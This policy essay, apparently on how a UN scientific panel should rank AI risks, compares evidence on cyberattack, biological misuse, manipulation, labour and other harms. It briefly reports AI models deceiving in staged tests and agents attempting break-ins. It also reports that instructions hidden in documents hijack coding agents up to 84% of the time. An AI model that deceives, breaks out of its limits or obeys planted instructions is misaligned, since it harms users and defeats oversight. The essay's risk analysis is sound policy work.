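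The EU code leaves out unemployment because the code is for developers. A developer can test whether its model helps people write malicious software, but not how the model will affect a country's job market. The UN Panel writes for governments, which can pay for retraining or change taxes. The absence of a risk from the EU list is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

All three bodies cover cyberattack, biological misuse, loss of control and manipulation. This agreement is less significant than it seems, because Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code and also helps to lead the other two bodies.

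### The evidence for eight risks

The next table compares the evidence for eight leading candidates. Under expert judgement, "above 10%" means that the Delphi experts put the risk's chance of causing catastrophe above 10% even with mitigation, and "concerned" refers to the UN's 2024 survey. The last column uses the IPCC's confidence levels to rate the evidence that AI is already making each harm substantially worse. No official body has issued these ratings.

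| Risk | Tests of models | Experiments with people | Statistics | Incidents | Expert judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Top models reproduce 83% of known flaws on one benchmark | Little evidence | Breach reports are rising, but AI's share is unknown | AI agents broke into outside companies | Above 10%, combined with weapons | High |
| Biological misuse | Good results on written questions | No clear gain in the laboratory, a fourfold gain at a computer | None | UN Panel cites none | Above 10%, combined with cyberattack | Low |
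| Loss of control | Deception in staged tests | Little evidence | No rate for ordinary use | Hugging Face; 10 of 122 runs in a British test | Under half concerned | Low |
| Manipulation and loss of shared facts | Further training makes models more persuasive | Conversations shift stated opinions | 82 deepfakes of public figures in a year | AI's effect on elections is disputed | 78% concerned | Medium |
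| Harm to children and vulnerable users | Harmful responses in 9% of interactions studied | Chatbots reduce loneliness in the short term | Sexual deepfakes of about 1.2 million children in 11 countries | Lawsuits over suicides, with the cause unproven | Children often named as vulnerable | High for sexual deepfakes, low for suicide |
| Labour disruption | Rapid gains in software, faults in office work | Mixed effects on working speed | A gap for young Americans, almost none in Denmark | Firms blame layoffs on AI, sometimes misleadingly | Above 10%, combined with inequality | Low |
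| Concentration of power | Not applicable | Not applicable | 75% of known top computing power is in one country | No clear case | 74% concerned; above 10% | High for markets, low for democracy |
| Environmental load | Not applicable | Not applicable | Data centres use more electricity, but AI's share is uncertain | Little evidence | Above 10% | Medium |

A risk can have a low rating and still deserve attention. Biological misuse is rated low because nobody has shown that AI has increased the danger much, but it could do more damage than any other risk in the table.

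The evidence on manipulation is strong in experiments but weak outside them. The UN Panel reports that one model that researchers had optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points in a laboratory, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. But nobody has shown that AI has made a whole society less able to agree on facts. For example, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference, but the role of social media in that case is still disputed.

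#### Agreement on cyberattack

The different kinds of evidence are most consistent for cyberattacks. The UN Panel reports that the top score on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software flaw, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Models have also found previously unknown flaws. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the affected code five million times without detecting the flaw. Investigators have since documented AI agents breaking into real companies, and the British and Japanese authorities report more attacks.

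Results from cyberattack tests probably carry over to the real world because a cyberattack happens entirely on computers. An AI agent can write code, run it, read the error message and try again without a skilled person's help. The software flaws in a benchmark are also much like those in a company's software, whereas answering a written question about a virus is very different from growing the virus.

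The agreement is only about AI's ability to attack. The damage also depends on defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The British agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all recent attacks. Cyberattack therefore scores high on likelihood and timing but lower on the difficulty of responding, at least where organisations can afford good security. AI coding agents also give defenders a new weakness, because attackers can hide instructions in the documents or code the agents read. The UN Panel reports that this worked on popular agents up to 84% of the time.

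#### Conflict over jobs and biology

The American and Danish employment studies have different results partly because they made different comparisons. Until economists make both comparisons in both countries, an assessment should list labour disruption as a priority for measurement and give the range of results without favouring either study.

In the two biology trials, AI helped novices much more at a computer than in a laboratory, perhaps because it supplies knowledge but not manual skill. An attacker who already has laboratory training might therefore gain more from AI than a novice would, but neither trial tested anyone with that training. Governments would learn much more about who poses the danger if the next trial included trained biologists as well as novices.

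### Present harms or rare catastrophes

People who want assessments to put present harms first can point to existing victims. The UN Panel cites an estimate that people have made sexual deepfakes of about 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South. A government that banned the apps used to make them could repeat the survey two years later to see whether the number had fallen, but it could not check a policy against human extinction this way. Many present harms also fall on people with little political influence, who may depend on an assessment to get any attention.

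Small harms can also add up. If people gradually stop believing genuine photographs and recordings, restoring their trust may be as hard as recovering from a single disaster. The tools for dealing with present harms, such as incident reporting, independent testing and clear legal liability, would also help prevent catastrophes.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that warnings about existential risk are free advertising for AI companies because they make the products sound extraordinarily powerful. Salvaggio also argues that both enthusiasts and pessimists concentrate on what a system can do and neglect the people who decide what it does. Some companies may well use the warnings as advertising, but the warnings could still be true, since a company can profit from a real danger.

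The main argument for putting catastrophes first is their size. Suppose AI creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people. That averages 10,000 deaths a year, so this risk would outrank a present harm that kills 1,000 people a year. Such a disaster is also irreversible, and governments could not learn from it in time to prevent it.

If the assessment favoured risks with countable victims, it would rank catastrophes last every year until one happened. People harmed today can also complain, sue and vote, which the victims of a future pandemic cannot do, and courts are already hearing cases about chatbots. Many of the pandemic's victims would be in poor countries with weak health systems, so concern for the disadvantaged is a reason to prioritise future harms as well as present ones.

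The ranking depends mainly on the probability. If the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the average falls to 100 deaths a year, and the present harm comes first. Experience can't show which figure is right, because even with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the world would have a 90% chance of getting through a century without an attack. Experts can offer estimates, but the Delphi study shows how much those depend on definitions.

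A single ranking would therefore look like a measurement but rest partly on a guess. The UN Panel would do better to keep two lists. It could rank present harms by how many people they affect, how badly, and whether they are growing. It could rank possible catastrophes by size and reversibility, and require each one to have a plausible mechanism and a measurable warning sign. For biological misuse, the sign could be the success rate of novices in a laboratory trial. For loss of control, it could be the share of agent runs that include an attempted break-in. Without these requirements, almost any imagined disaster could top the list if somebody multiplied its probability by a large enough number of deaths.

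Governments would still have to decide how to divide their money between the two lists, because the Panel has no mandate to make that choice about values.

### Who is responsible for the risk

Salvaggio's main criticism concerns the UN Panel's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. The OECD removed both points in 2023, and the EU restored the reference to design in its 2024 AI Act. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning design or objectives.

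According to Salvaggio, this wording makes AI sound like something that arose by itself, and governments that copy it may forget to hold developers responsible. Salvaggio also objects that the Panel mostly uses language models as examples of harm and other kinds of AI as examples of benefit. The Panel does cite the protein-prediction system AlphaFold and eye-screening software among the benefits, and chatbots among the harms.

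The criticism of the definition is partly right. The Panel's explanation mentions people only as the source of the texts and images that AI learns from, not as the makers of the systems. Elsewhere the Panel is much clearer about responsibility. It says that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm in information systems, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and that private firms make most decisions about safeguards and release. A definition also has less legal effect than Salvaggio suggests. The EU's definition does not mention human-defined objectives either, yet the AI Act places many duties on developers.

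The names of risks probably matter more than the definition of AI. The same incident could be called "loss of control", which draws attention to the AI system, or "release without adequate safeguards", which draws attention to the company. The UN Panel could avoid this problem by recording, for every priority risk, who makes the decisions that raise or lower it. The Delphi researchers have already asked experts about this, so the Panel could start with their answers.

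### Military AI and national differences

The UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI, although states' use of AI in armed conflict ranked second among 14 concerns in the UN's own survey. If the Panel's list of priority risks leaves it out, readers could conclude that the risk is small. The Panel should therefore list AI use in armed conflict and note that it falls outside the mandate.

The gap also affects risks that the Panel does cover. Its rating for biological misuse will leave out military programmes, which may have far more money and expertise than terrorists, and its rating for cyberattack will leave out attacks by armies. Someone else would have to assess the military risks, preferably with the same criteria, so that governments could combine the two assessments.

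No global list of priority risks will suit every country, because countries differ in how much AI they use and how much risk they will accept, as Fournier-Tombs points out in The Global Observatory. Using little AI limits some harms, such as students relying too heavily on chatbots, but not all of them, so Fournier-Tombs's suggestion that a country with little AI has little AI risk is only partly right. Criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that has never bought an AI product, and the UN Panel considers the global South especially exposed because it depends on foreign software and has fewer resources for recovery.

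The UN already has ways of combining national assessments. It can do the analysis itself, as it does for the risk of famine, or ask governments to assess themselves by a common method and report back, as they do for epidemics and nuclear safety. Self-assessment costs the UN less and uses local knowledge, but the quality varies and some reports arrive late or incomplete. Fournier-Tombs expects the Panel to start with global risks and suggests adding national assessments over time. A country where most people get their news by phone in a poorly tested language might then rank false information first, while one with many call centres might rank job losses first. If both used the same criteria, their rankings would be comparable despite the different order.
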